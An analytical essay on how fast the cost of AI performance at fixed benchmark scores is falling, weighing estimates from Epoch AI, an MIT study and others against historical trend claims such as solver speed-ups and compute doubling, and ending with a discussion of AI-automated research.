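*Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, lists the five tests behind the estimate: GPQA Diamond's science questions, the first three levels of FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, chess puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. All five data series start in 2023. For each score on each test, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at a given time, counting both the price per token and the number of tokens used.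 They were measuring what a customer who always switched to the cheapest option would pay, which TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) distinguishes from the average price of AI products.

In the example that most press accounts repeat, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004. (OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that January and o3 itself in April, so the example may concern o3-mini.) The 75% is on a scale where guessing scores zero, and corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct. Pplware puts the fall in cost at 725-fold. That is more than 80-fold a year, far above the 13-fold average.

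The report also compares AI with older technologies. The halving times below follow from the yearly rates that Pplware gives.

| Technology | Period | Fall in cost per year | Cost halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home electricity, US | 1892–1973 | 1.05× | 14 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16× | 4.7 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51× | 1.7 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84× | 1.1 years |
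| AI at a fixed test score | since 2023 | 13× | 3.2 months |

On a logarithmic scale, AI's cost has fallen about four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing. Emberson and Roodman concede that the comparison mixes unlike products, since a kilowatt-hour is much more uniform than an AI model's answer. The AI series also covers only three years of a young technology, while the others average over decades that include both slow and fast stretches.

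The rate in the computing row, 1.51-fold a year, is nearly the same as the 1.49-fold that Epoch AI finds for AI chips since 2023, so computing power is getting cheaper about as fast as it did in the last century. The rest of the 13-fold yearly fall in cost, 8.7-fold (13 divided by 1.49), must come from software, competition and everything else besides chips.

### Differences between tests and between old and new abilities

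Rates of decline varied widely around the 13-fold average. Costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on the game puzzles, or about 7-fold to 9-fold a year, and by 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics, or 16-fold to 19-fold a year. Not every decline was steady. According to Martindale, costs on FrontierMath barely moved between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped steeply in mid-2026.

Part of the spread may come from developers training their models for particular tests. Epoch AI built random elements into some of its tests to make this harder, and according to Martindale, costs fell faster on the tests without them. If the 7-fold to 9-fold fall on game puzzles were the true rate and the faster falls elsewhere came from this training, the average would be overstated by half or more. But models might also have improved faster at mathematics because customers want it more than chess puzzles, so the gap is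 at most a rough bound on the effect of training for tests.

The cost of a given score also falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Across the five tests, it fell by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) at that point and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. The slowdown depends on how long ago a model first reached the score, not on the calendar date, which weakens Martindale's suggestion that it may be a sign of flagging AI progress. The cost of a score first reached in 2026 can start falling by 66% a quarter even as the cost of an older score levels off.

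Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to offer a new ability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Latecomers can also use cheaper methods, such as distillation, which would produce the same pattern. A third possible cause is that the first model to reach a score often does so only by reasoning at great length, while the next model reaches it easily. For an ability that has been on the market for two years, 4.7-fold a year is a better guide than 13-fold.

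Emberson and Roodman warn against treating the figures as exact, because they have only three years of data and several reasonable ways to average it. But they say the price has indisputably fallen very fast.

### The price of a token and the cost of an answer

Earlier estimates mostly tracked the price per token of models with a given test score. In late 2024, the venture-capital firm a16z estimated that this price was falling roughly tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years, but conceded that developers could have trained models on the test it used. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of models at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. That is about 21-fold a year.

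Epoch AI made the widest comparison of this kind in 2025. It chose milestones on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, and for each milestone fitted a line through the prices of the cheapest models that had reached it. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of about 50-fold across the 21 milestones in its table. The table includes the two prices from the AI Index, $20 and $0.07, so the two sources aren't independent evidence.

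The steepest price trends cover the shortest periods. The 900-fold rate comes from seven months of prices after the release of GPT-4o, and Epoch AI doubts that the most recent falls will persist. Some milestones were also easy to reach. For example, GPT-4 got 33% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gets 25%. According to the fitted line, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year, but the actual price fell only about 27-fold a year, from $37.50 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $0.12 for Microsoft's Phi 4 in December 2024.

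A per-token comparison can also use the price of a different model from the one it names. In a passage Willison (2025) quotes from *Three Observations*, Altman says the price per token dropped about 150-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens at release, a fifth of GPT-4's price. The much smaller GPT-4o mini cost $0.26, a 144-fold drop from GPT-4's price, so Altman's figure seems to describe that model.

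The larger trouble with token prices is that people buy answers, and models differ in how many tokens they use to produce one. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a measure that takes this into account, the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost per correct answer = (price per token × tokens per answer) / share of answers correct

Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 500 tokens per answer and gets 40% right. A correct answer costs 1.25 cents. A newer reasoning model charges $1 per million tokens but writes 5,000 tokens before it settles on an answer, and gets 80% right. A correct answer now costs 0.625 cents. The price per token has fallen tenfold and the cost of a correct answer only twofold. (The measure assumes that the customer can recognise a correct answer and try again after a wrong one, which is easier in programming than in medicine.)

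If token prices at a fixed score fell 50-fold a year while the tokens used per answer rose fivefold, the cost per answer would fall tenfold. That would be enough to reconcile Epoch AI's two reports, but nobody has measured such a rise, and the reports also cover different years and tests. The cost per answer can also fall faster than token prices, since a new model may need fewer tokens than its predecessor to reach the same score.

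Estimated price declines are slower still when ability isn't held fixed. Du (2026) tracks token prices by market tier in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and finds that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. These rates, 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year, are only modestly faster than a two-year doubling. The models in each tier also improve over time, so customers gain more than the falling price suggests.

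*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) attempts to build a price index for finished tasks. It multiplies each model's posted price by the number of output tokens the model uses on a fixed set of tests, then applies a hedonic regression, which statistical agencies use to separate changes in a product's price from changes in its quality. The result is inconclusive because every interval for the yearly change in the price per task includes zero, and some of the main estimates show the price rising while others show it falling.

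This doesn't contradict the 13-fold figure, because the index couldn't have reliably detected such a fall. Its per-task series covers only 16 months and uses token counts from July or August 2026 for every earlier month. In Emberson and Roodman's data for the same months, 87 models were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score, and the series includes only 14 of them. The paper says that it can't test their result. It does show how little public data exists on the number of tokens models use, and nobody can check the cost of an answer without that data.

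### Taking chips and competition out of the price

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to divide a price fall into its causes. It comes from MIT, where Hans Gundlach also led the experiments on scale-dependent gains. The team collected old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025 and used the cheapest provider of each model. To calculate the cost of running a whole test, they combined these prices with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

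For each test they fitted the equation

ln(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years and logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at an unchanged score. On GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, so the cost fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The main results use only models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. A customer who cares only about score and cost would choose from these models. Their cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, which Gundlach and colleagues summarise as 5-fold to 10-fold. On SWE-bench Verified the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise, which is too wide to establish that the cost fell.

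They give three reasons why their rates are so much lower than Epoch AI's per-token rates. They count the tokens used, they leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they fit each line to many more models.

To isolate the software gain, they first remove competition. They do this by looking only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it. They then divide by the yearly fall in the cost of computing power, for which they use 1.43. For GPQA Diamond the calculation is

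4.602 / 1.43 ≈ 3.22

and the remaining 3.2-fold a year is their estimate of algorithmic progress. AIME gives almost the same answer.

| Fall in cost per year (90% interval) | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the frontier | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) |
| Open models on the frontier | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) |
| Open models, after dividing by 1.43 | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |

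Dividing the table's first row by its second gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition, a factor of 1.15 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. On a logarithmic scale, software then accounts for 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond, chips for 21% and competition for 9%. On AIME the shares are 48%, 15% and 37%. Competition's share on GPQA Diamond could easily be zero, because the intervals there for all models and for open models overlap almost entirely.

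The hardware factor seems to be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues cite Rahman for a 30% yearly fall in cost, which gives a factor of 1.43 (1/0.7). But Rahman found that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.3 and a 23% fall in cost. With 1.3, the software gain is 3.5-fold on GPQA Diamond and 3.6-fold on AIME. With Epoch AI's newer factor of 1.49, it is 3.1-fold on both, so the headline estimate of "around 3×" still holds with either factor.

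Computing power per dollar may not be the right thing to divide by. By Epoch AI's index, which also counts memory, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 1.8 times as much as its computing capacity in the year to November 2026. If chips had also improved that much faster at running models during the MIT study's period, hardware would account for about 2.6-fold a year, leaving only 1.7-fold for software. The index covers a later year and a particular kind of use, so this calculation is a reason for caution about the method, not a better estimate.

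The remainder also includes more than algorithms in the usual sense. Gundlach and colleagues count better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as part of it. It also includes quantisation and better serving software, unless the hardware figure already reflects them. Developers can also save money on each answer by spending more on training, and those savings are part of the remainder too.

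The choice of models is a harder problem for the 3-fold estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues include all 72 observations of open models on GPQA Diamond instead of the 35 on the frontier, the cost falls only 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware adjustment this becomes 0.85, which would mean that models needed slightly more computation each year for the same score. They answer that developers of other models pursue different goals, such as speed or skills that the test doesn't cover. That's a fair reason to use the frontier to measure what is possible, but the 3-fold gain describes the models with the best performance for their price, not the typical open model.

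### How much competition could explain

A profit margin, however large, affects how fast prices fall only if it changes. Margins on closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can sell, might have a long way to fall. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and find that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. If sellers of closed models cut their margins enough to eliminate that tenfold difference over two years, their prices would fall 3.2-fold a year with no improvement in technology.

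The difference has persisted, which suggests that customers pay for something besides test scores, perhaps reliability or familiarity. It also means sellers of closed models still have room to cut prices. Fortune (2026) reported in September that tokens were starting to be priced like salt or wheat, and quoted an analyst who attributed the decline partly to AI companies being forced to make cuts.

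The MIT data may contain one such cut. Among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect competition was the cause. Price wars can speed up the fall for a year or two, but they end when margins are gone, whereas better chips and methods can keep lowering costs. Forecasts should therefore rely more on the open-model rates of about 4.6-fold a year than on the 11.7-fold or 13-fold rates.

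### Energy per correct answer

Energy offers a way to measure both gains without prices or profits. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) examines local models, the kind small enough to run on a customer's own machine, and divides their accuracy on chat and reasoning questions by the power the hardware draws. This ratio rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7:

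3.1 × 1.7 ≈ 5.3

That is a yearly gain of 1.8-fold from models, 1.3-fold from chips and 2.3-fold together. Models account for 68% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, about the same as software's share on GPQA Diamond in the MIT study. Over the two years, chips alone improved by less than the factor of 2 that Moore's Law would have given, while the combined gain was well above it. The two gains do multiply, as the popular claim says, but the measured factors give a doubling every ten months rather than every three.

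Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1-fold figure as similar to their own estimate of around 3-fold a year. But the 3.1-fold gain is over two years, so the two estimates are much further apart than they look.

Accuracy per watt isn't quite the reverse of energy per correct answer, because a watt measures how fast a machine uses energy. The energy per correct answer also depends on time:

energy per correct answer = (power × time per answer) / share of answers correct

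Accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes. If two chips run models that are right 80% of the time, a 50-watt chip that needs 20 seconds per answer uses 1,250 joules per correct answer, while a 100-watt chip that needs 5 seconds uses 625, despite having half the accuracy per watt. This matters for reasoning models, which can take many times longer to answer at the same power. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so a rise from 45% to 90% counts as only a doubling, even if no earlier model could have reached 90% however much power it used.

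Local chips still used 1.4 to 7.4 times as much energy per question as cloud chips. But energy is a small part of what a company pays to run models in the cloud. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of power costs about $0.6 billion a year, compared with the $10 billion to $13 billion that Dylan Patel estimated for renting a gigawatt of computing capacity. Halving the energy per answer would cut that bill by only 2% or 3%.

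### Rising costs at the frontier

The best available answers have become more expensive, even though the cost of answers of a given quality has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the model with the record score on each of their three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. In their example, inference gets ten times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified.

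Higher spending also accounts for some of the rise in scores. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose 3.7-fold a year among models on the price–performance frontier. At a fixed cost, they only doubled each year, which is about half the rate on the logit scale. The same adjustment cut the rate by only 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved models' mathematics and programming without making each answer more expensive. Their evidence from record-setting models alone is thin, since only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and adjusting for cost did not change their trend.

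Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes the common view that frontier AI is becoming unaffordable. Its post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of a higher cost per task. Models may take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may use more computation relative to what a person would charge for the same task. In another post, the organisation estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the models improved.

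That is a better reply to the worry about long tasks than to the MIT findings. GPQA Diamond contains the same questions every year, and a human expert's fee for answering them doesn't rise 3-fold to 18-fold. Newer models do solve harder questions in the set, but at least part of the increase on such a test must come from using more computation per question.

Epoch AI argues that the high cost of a record score may not last, because the cost of reaching a given ability drops so quickly. If a new record costs 18 times as much as the last one and the cost then falls 13-fold a year, the new score will cost what the old one did after about 14 months. At the MIT rate for GPQA Diamond, 5.3-fold a year, this takes 21 months. Many customers don't wait for the cost to fall. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), the abstract of a talk by Andrey Fradkin, reports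 that the average price per token, weighted by use, has stayed relatively flat even though the price per unit of intelligence has fallen.

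## How should a trend claim of this kind be weighed?

People made similar claims about other kinds of software long before today's AI systems, and enough time has passed to check one of the best known.

### The 43-million-fold speed-up

Linear programming finds the best plan when all the costs and limits are simple sums, for example the cheapest production schedule for a group of factories. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a body of senior scientists who advise the US President, used it as evidence in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), under the heading "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law". The example came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. A certain production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. The council divided the gain like this:

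1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms) = 43,000,000

The total is right, since 82 years contain about 43 million minutes. It means the speed of solving this problem doubled every seven months for 15 years.

The 82-year figure is for only one problem, and nobody ran it for that long. Slides from Gurobi (2017), a company that sells optimisation software, describe what is probably the same problem, with about 1.6 million variables, and a test of 1988 software on a 2002 computer. If better algorithms made a 43,000-fold difference, the old software would have needed about 30 days on the newer machine, which is short enough to measure. The 82 years probably come from multiplying those 30 days by an estimate of how much faster processors had become.

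Other linear programs improved much less. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) quotes an earlier conclusion by the researcher Robert Bixby that machines and algorithms each brought a thousandfold gain between 1987 and 2001. The gain from algorithms in the council's example was 43 times as large as the one Bixby reported.

Koch and colleagues compared the best commercial programs of about 2001 with those of 2020, running both on the same modern computer. Better algorithms had made solving linear programs about nine times faster in two decades. At the rate of Bixby's thousandfold gain in 14 years, the speedup would have been about 19,000-fold. For mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers (such as a number of trucks), the gain was about 50-fold. Faster computers contributed a further factor of about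 20 in both cases.

These figures include only problems that both generations of software could solve within a day, and they leave out what Koch and colleagues consider the main achievement. In a standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems, 149 defeated all the old programs even on a modern computer, while the new ones solved them in 104 seconds on average. No speed-up factor can describe that change without an arbitrary rule for the unsolved problems:

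| Treatment of problems the old programs couldn't solve | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50× |
| Count each as 1 hour | 37× |
| Count each as 24 hours | 335× |
| Count each as 10 times 24 hours | 1,647× |
| Count each as 100 times 24 hours | 8,125× |

The choice of problem matters even more. New software on a new computer solved one problem 33 times as fast as old software on an old computer, and another 43,725 times as fast. Someone who picked the second problem could again announce a 43,000-fold gain, although this one includes the effect of the faster computer.

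Koch and colleagues also found that algorithmic and hardware progress no longer reinforce each other as they once did. Better algorithms for mixed-integer problems mostly reduce the number of branches the software has to search. Newer chips mostly add cores, which search more branches at once, so better algorithms leave the extra cores less to do. Algorithm and hardware gains measured separately may therefore not multiply on the same problem.

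Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that the council had generalized to many fields from linear programming alone. Their survey of 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers covered 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods for one problem. Nearly half of the families had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion.

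Problem size matters because a better algorithm often changes how the work grows with size. If one method of sorting n items takes n² steps and a newer one takes n·log₂(n), the newer method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. The scale-dependent gains in AI training also grow with size, but much more slowly.

Algorithm families also improve in rare jumps, unlike chips. The 13-month doubling that Hernandez and Brown cite for optimisation software is a poor guide to how software normally improves. It is smooth partly because it averages many problems of different difficulty, and they call it the fastest progress they know of in a related field over that period.

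### The 3.4-month doubling

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since about 2012. It later added results going back to 1959 and found that computation had doubled about every two years before 2012, roughly in line with Moore's Law. The data came from well-known results that used a lot of computation for their time, so the trend describes the largest training runs rather than ordinary research.

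Someone using those 53 years of data in 2012 would have forecast about a sixfold increase over the next five years. The actual increase was 300,000-fold, mainly because researchers used more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Even a long data series doesn't make a forecast reliable when spending patterns change.

The fast trend didn't last at its original rate either. According to Epoch AI, training computation for the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, growing about 10,000-fold. At the original rate of a doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown 1.2 million-fold, about 120 times as much. Part of the apparent slowdown may come from the choice of models, because OpenAI's sample included systems other than language models, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero.

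OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, and called it a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. It also wrote that absolute limits were far away, because the largest runs used a few million dollars of hardware while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on it. But at the 2018 rate, computation would grow 11.5-fold a year. If chips improved by 40% a year, spending would have to grow about 8.2-fold a year, and a $5 million purchase would reach a trillion dollars in less than six years.

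Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) applied similar reasoning to the later trend, which Epoch AI then put at 4.5-fold a year. It predicted that training runs would stop getting longer, leaving only growth in spending (about 2.6-fold a year) and in computation per dollar (about 1.35-fold), which together give 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's fivefold figure from late 2026 doesn't show this slowdown, but a slowdown would take some time to appear in a rate fitted to all the data since 2020.

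### How quickly forecasts go wrong

Even a trend that someone has measured correctly becomes a less reliable forecast the further ahead it goes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how quickly this happens, using cost data for 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

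Here μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the cost ended up the year before, so the shocks accumulate. If costs instead followed a fixed line with noise around it, they would return to the line after a bad year.

To forecast τ years ahead, you take the latest cost and add τ times the average change over the past m years. The variance of the error is

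K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year you extend the trend.

Transistors make a good example. Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of prices, so m is 37. The average yearly change in the logarithm is −0.50, which means that the cost fell by about 39% a year, and K is 0.24. For a forecast ten years ahead:

1. τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/37 ≈ 12.7
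2. The standard deviation is 0.24 × √12.7 ≈ 0.86.
3. Two standard deviations are 1.71, and e^1.71 ≈ 5.5.

The central forecast is that the cost falls 148-fold. The 95% band extends a factor of 5.5 in either direction, from 27-fold to about 820-fold.

Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, and ignoring this made the predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. The last column below uses Farmer and Lafond's longer formula, which corrects for this.

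| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | Multiply or divide by (independent shocks) | Multiply or divide by (shocks in runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6× | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12× | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 148× | 5.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 22,000× | 14 | 37 |

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested its method by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. The errors grew with time much as the corrected formula predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. That is more encouraging than the history of training computation, though the paper's data are costs, while training computation also depends on how much companies choose to spend.

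Most AI series are far shorter than the one for transistors. With five yearly changes instead of 37, the simple ten-year factor rises from 5.5 to 14, even before allowing for the poorer estimate of K. With only three changes, the formula fails because the expected squared error is infinite. Collecting monthly instead of yearly prices would improve the estimate of K but not of the drift, which depends only on the first and last prices.

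Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. The fastest in their data, DNA sequencing, had an average yearly change in log cost of −0.84 and a K of 0.83. A 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI answers is about three times as fast on the same log scale, so nobody has tested the method on anything similar.

It is also unclear whether progress should be extrapolated over time. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, however long that takes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on production and finds that the two usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. While AI spending grows steadily, the two approaches will be hard to tell apart. If spending slowed, only a forecast based on production would automatically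 predict slower progress.

### Seven tests

The following tests cover most of the ways a trend claim can mislead. The last column gives examples from solvers, transistors and AI.

| Test | Question | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Does a doubling mean the same thing at every level? | 37-fold or 8,125-fold speed-up from the same solvers |
| Baseline | What is the new system compared with? | Efficiency of the same models growing 63% a year against an LSTM, 0% against a dense Transformer |
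| Scale | At what size does the gain apply? | 100-fold or 50,000-fold gain from the same sorting method |
| Record-holders | Do ordinary cases show the same trend? | Open models' cost falling 4.6-fold a year at the frontier, 1.2-fold among all models |
| Double counting | Does one factor already include part of the other? | 4-bit numbers making a model 4 times as fast, not 16 |
| Interval | Which other rates fit the data? | Training computation halving every 2 months or every 22 |
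| Length of series | How far does the forecast go beyond the data? | Ten-year error factor of 5.5 with 37 yearly changes, 14 with five |

It makes sense to check first whether the claim uses the wrong unit or counts one gain twice. More data can narrow an interval or lengthen a series, but if either error is present, it will only make the wrong number more precise.

### A laptop and Moore's Law

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The top model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The article treats this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's Law.

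The main problem is that the rate of progress depends on the unit. The index is an average of test scores, so we can treat its rise from 10 to 47 as a rise from 10% to 47% of answers right. The share of right answers then doubled every 10.7 months. But the share of wrong answers fell from 90% to 53%, halving every 31 months, which is slower than Moore's Law. The odds of a right answer rose eightfold, doubling every 8 months. All three rates describe the same two scores, and Moore's Law gives no reason to choose one over the others.

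A percentage score also can't keep doubling. At the article's doubling rate, it would reach 102% by May 2027. The article instead forecasts about 75%, which implies a doubling time of nearly 18 months.

The series has smaller faults too. It has only five points. The score falls from 16 to 14 between October 2024 and March 2025, even though a laptop that could run the better model in October could still run it in March. Memory speed rose by about half over the two years, which matters because the article counts only models that produce at least five tokens per second. The scores come from full-precision versions on servers, but the winning model fits on the laptop only when most of its parameters are compressed to about 2 bits each. The article acknowledges that compressed copies score somewhat lower.

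The improvement in small models is large even without the comparison with Moore's Law. In May 2026, a 27-billion-parameter model that took up 15 gigabytes scored 46, while the best model that fit in 128 gigabytes two years earlier had scored 10. To compare this improvement with hardware progress, we'd need to know what it would have cost in 2024 to run a model that scored 46, if one had existed.

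### Two doubling times of about 88 days

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that AI models' time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every 88.6 days since 2024. The densing law combined with Moore's Law gives a doubling time of 88 days. The match is a coincidence, so the first figure does not confirm the second.

Two quantities can double at the same rate without being related. METR tested the most capable models, whose developers had been spending more on training every year, whereas the densing law describes the best small open models. Higher training budgets can lengthen the time horizon even if density stays the same. Small models can also become denser without any model becoming able to do longer tasks than the best models already do.

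The match also depends on which version of each figure we choose. METR's doubling time is 131 days if the series starts in 2023 and about 196 days if it starts in 2019. In the later version of the densing law, density doubles every 3.5 months, which raises the combined figure to about 94 days. Neither estimate is nearly precise enough to support a match to within a day.

If the two trends were linked as Ho and colleagues' equations suggest, they would not match. In those equations, the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power of 0.62. If models' effective size worked like effective compute, doubling it every 88 days would double the time horizon only every 142 days.

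Coincidences like this are easy to find by comparing enough AI trends, because many have similar doubling times. For example, the cost of a fixed level of performance halves about every 97 days, and effective compute doubles about every 92 days if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. A density forecast that an outside group made in advance and then checked on new models would be better evidence for the densing law.

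### Could AI-run research steepen the curve?

People did most of the research behind all these trends. If AI systems take over more of it, the trends could become steeper through the feedback that Davidson considers, in which better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at research.

Developers do report growing automation, though people still set the research priorities. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though the company used its own models to make the ratings. That same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

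Yet Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that AI does 26% of the work instantly and people do the other 74% as slowly as before. The whole project then takes 74% of the original time, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.35. Doubling the pace would require AI to do half the work in no time at all. (The calculation assumes a fixed amount of work. AI could also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, as long as there are enough chips.)

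The same arithmetic supports people who expect acceleration later. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast. Most of the speed-up comes when AI does nearly all the work, so the lack of a large speed-up at 26% is weak evidence that one won't come later. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, which could be an early sign of acceleration if higher spending on computation doesn't explain it.

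Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he estimates that this self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks each improvement takes more resources than the last because ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to keep up the current pace. If so, the trend could stay steady even while AI is speeding up research, because the growing difficulty of the research would cancel out AI's help.

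A simple model shows what a loop of that strength would do. Suppose each gain in ability leads, through better research, to a further gain f times as large. The total is then

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

as long as f is less than 1. At 1 or more, the sum has no limit and progress runs away. If we read Naam's estimate as an f of 0.1 to 0.2, the loop makes growth 11% to 25% faster. Algorithmic efficiency that would otherwise triple each year would grow 3.4-fold to 3.9-fold. The curve would be steeper but still an ordinary exponential. To double the pace, f would have to be 0.5.

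Naam assumes that current data can show how strong the loop is, while people who expect a runaway think the loop will strengthen as AI takes over the remaining tasks. He says he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that we need better data. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions.

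Automation may also have to make up for slower growth in training computation, which Redwood Research expected by about 2029 because of limits on investment or chip production. If spending growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, training computation would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold. Algorithmic efficiency would then have to grow 6.8-fold a year instead of threefold to keep effective compute rising at its present rate. A loop as weak as Naam's would raise efficiency growth to 3.9-fold a year at most, so progress could slow even while AI was speeding up the research.
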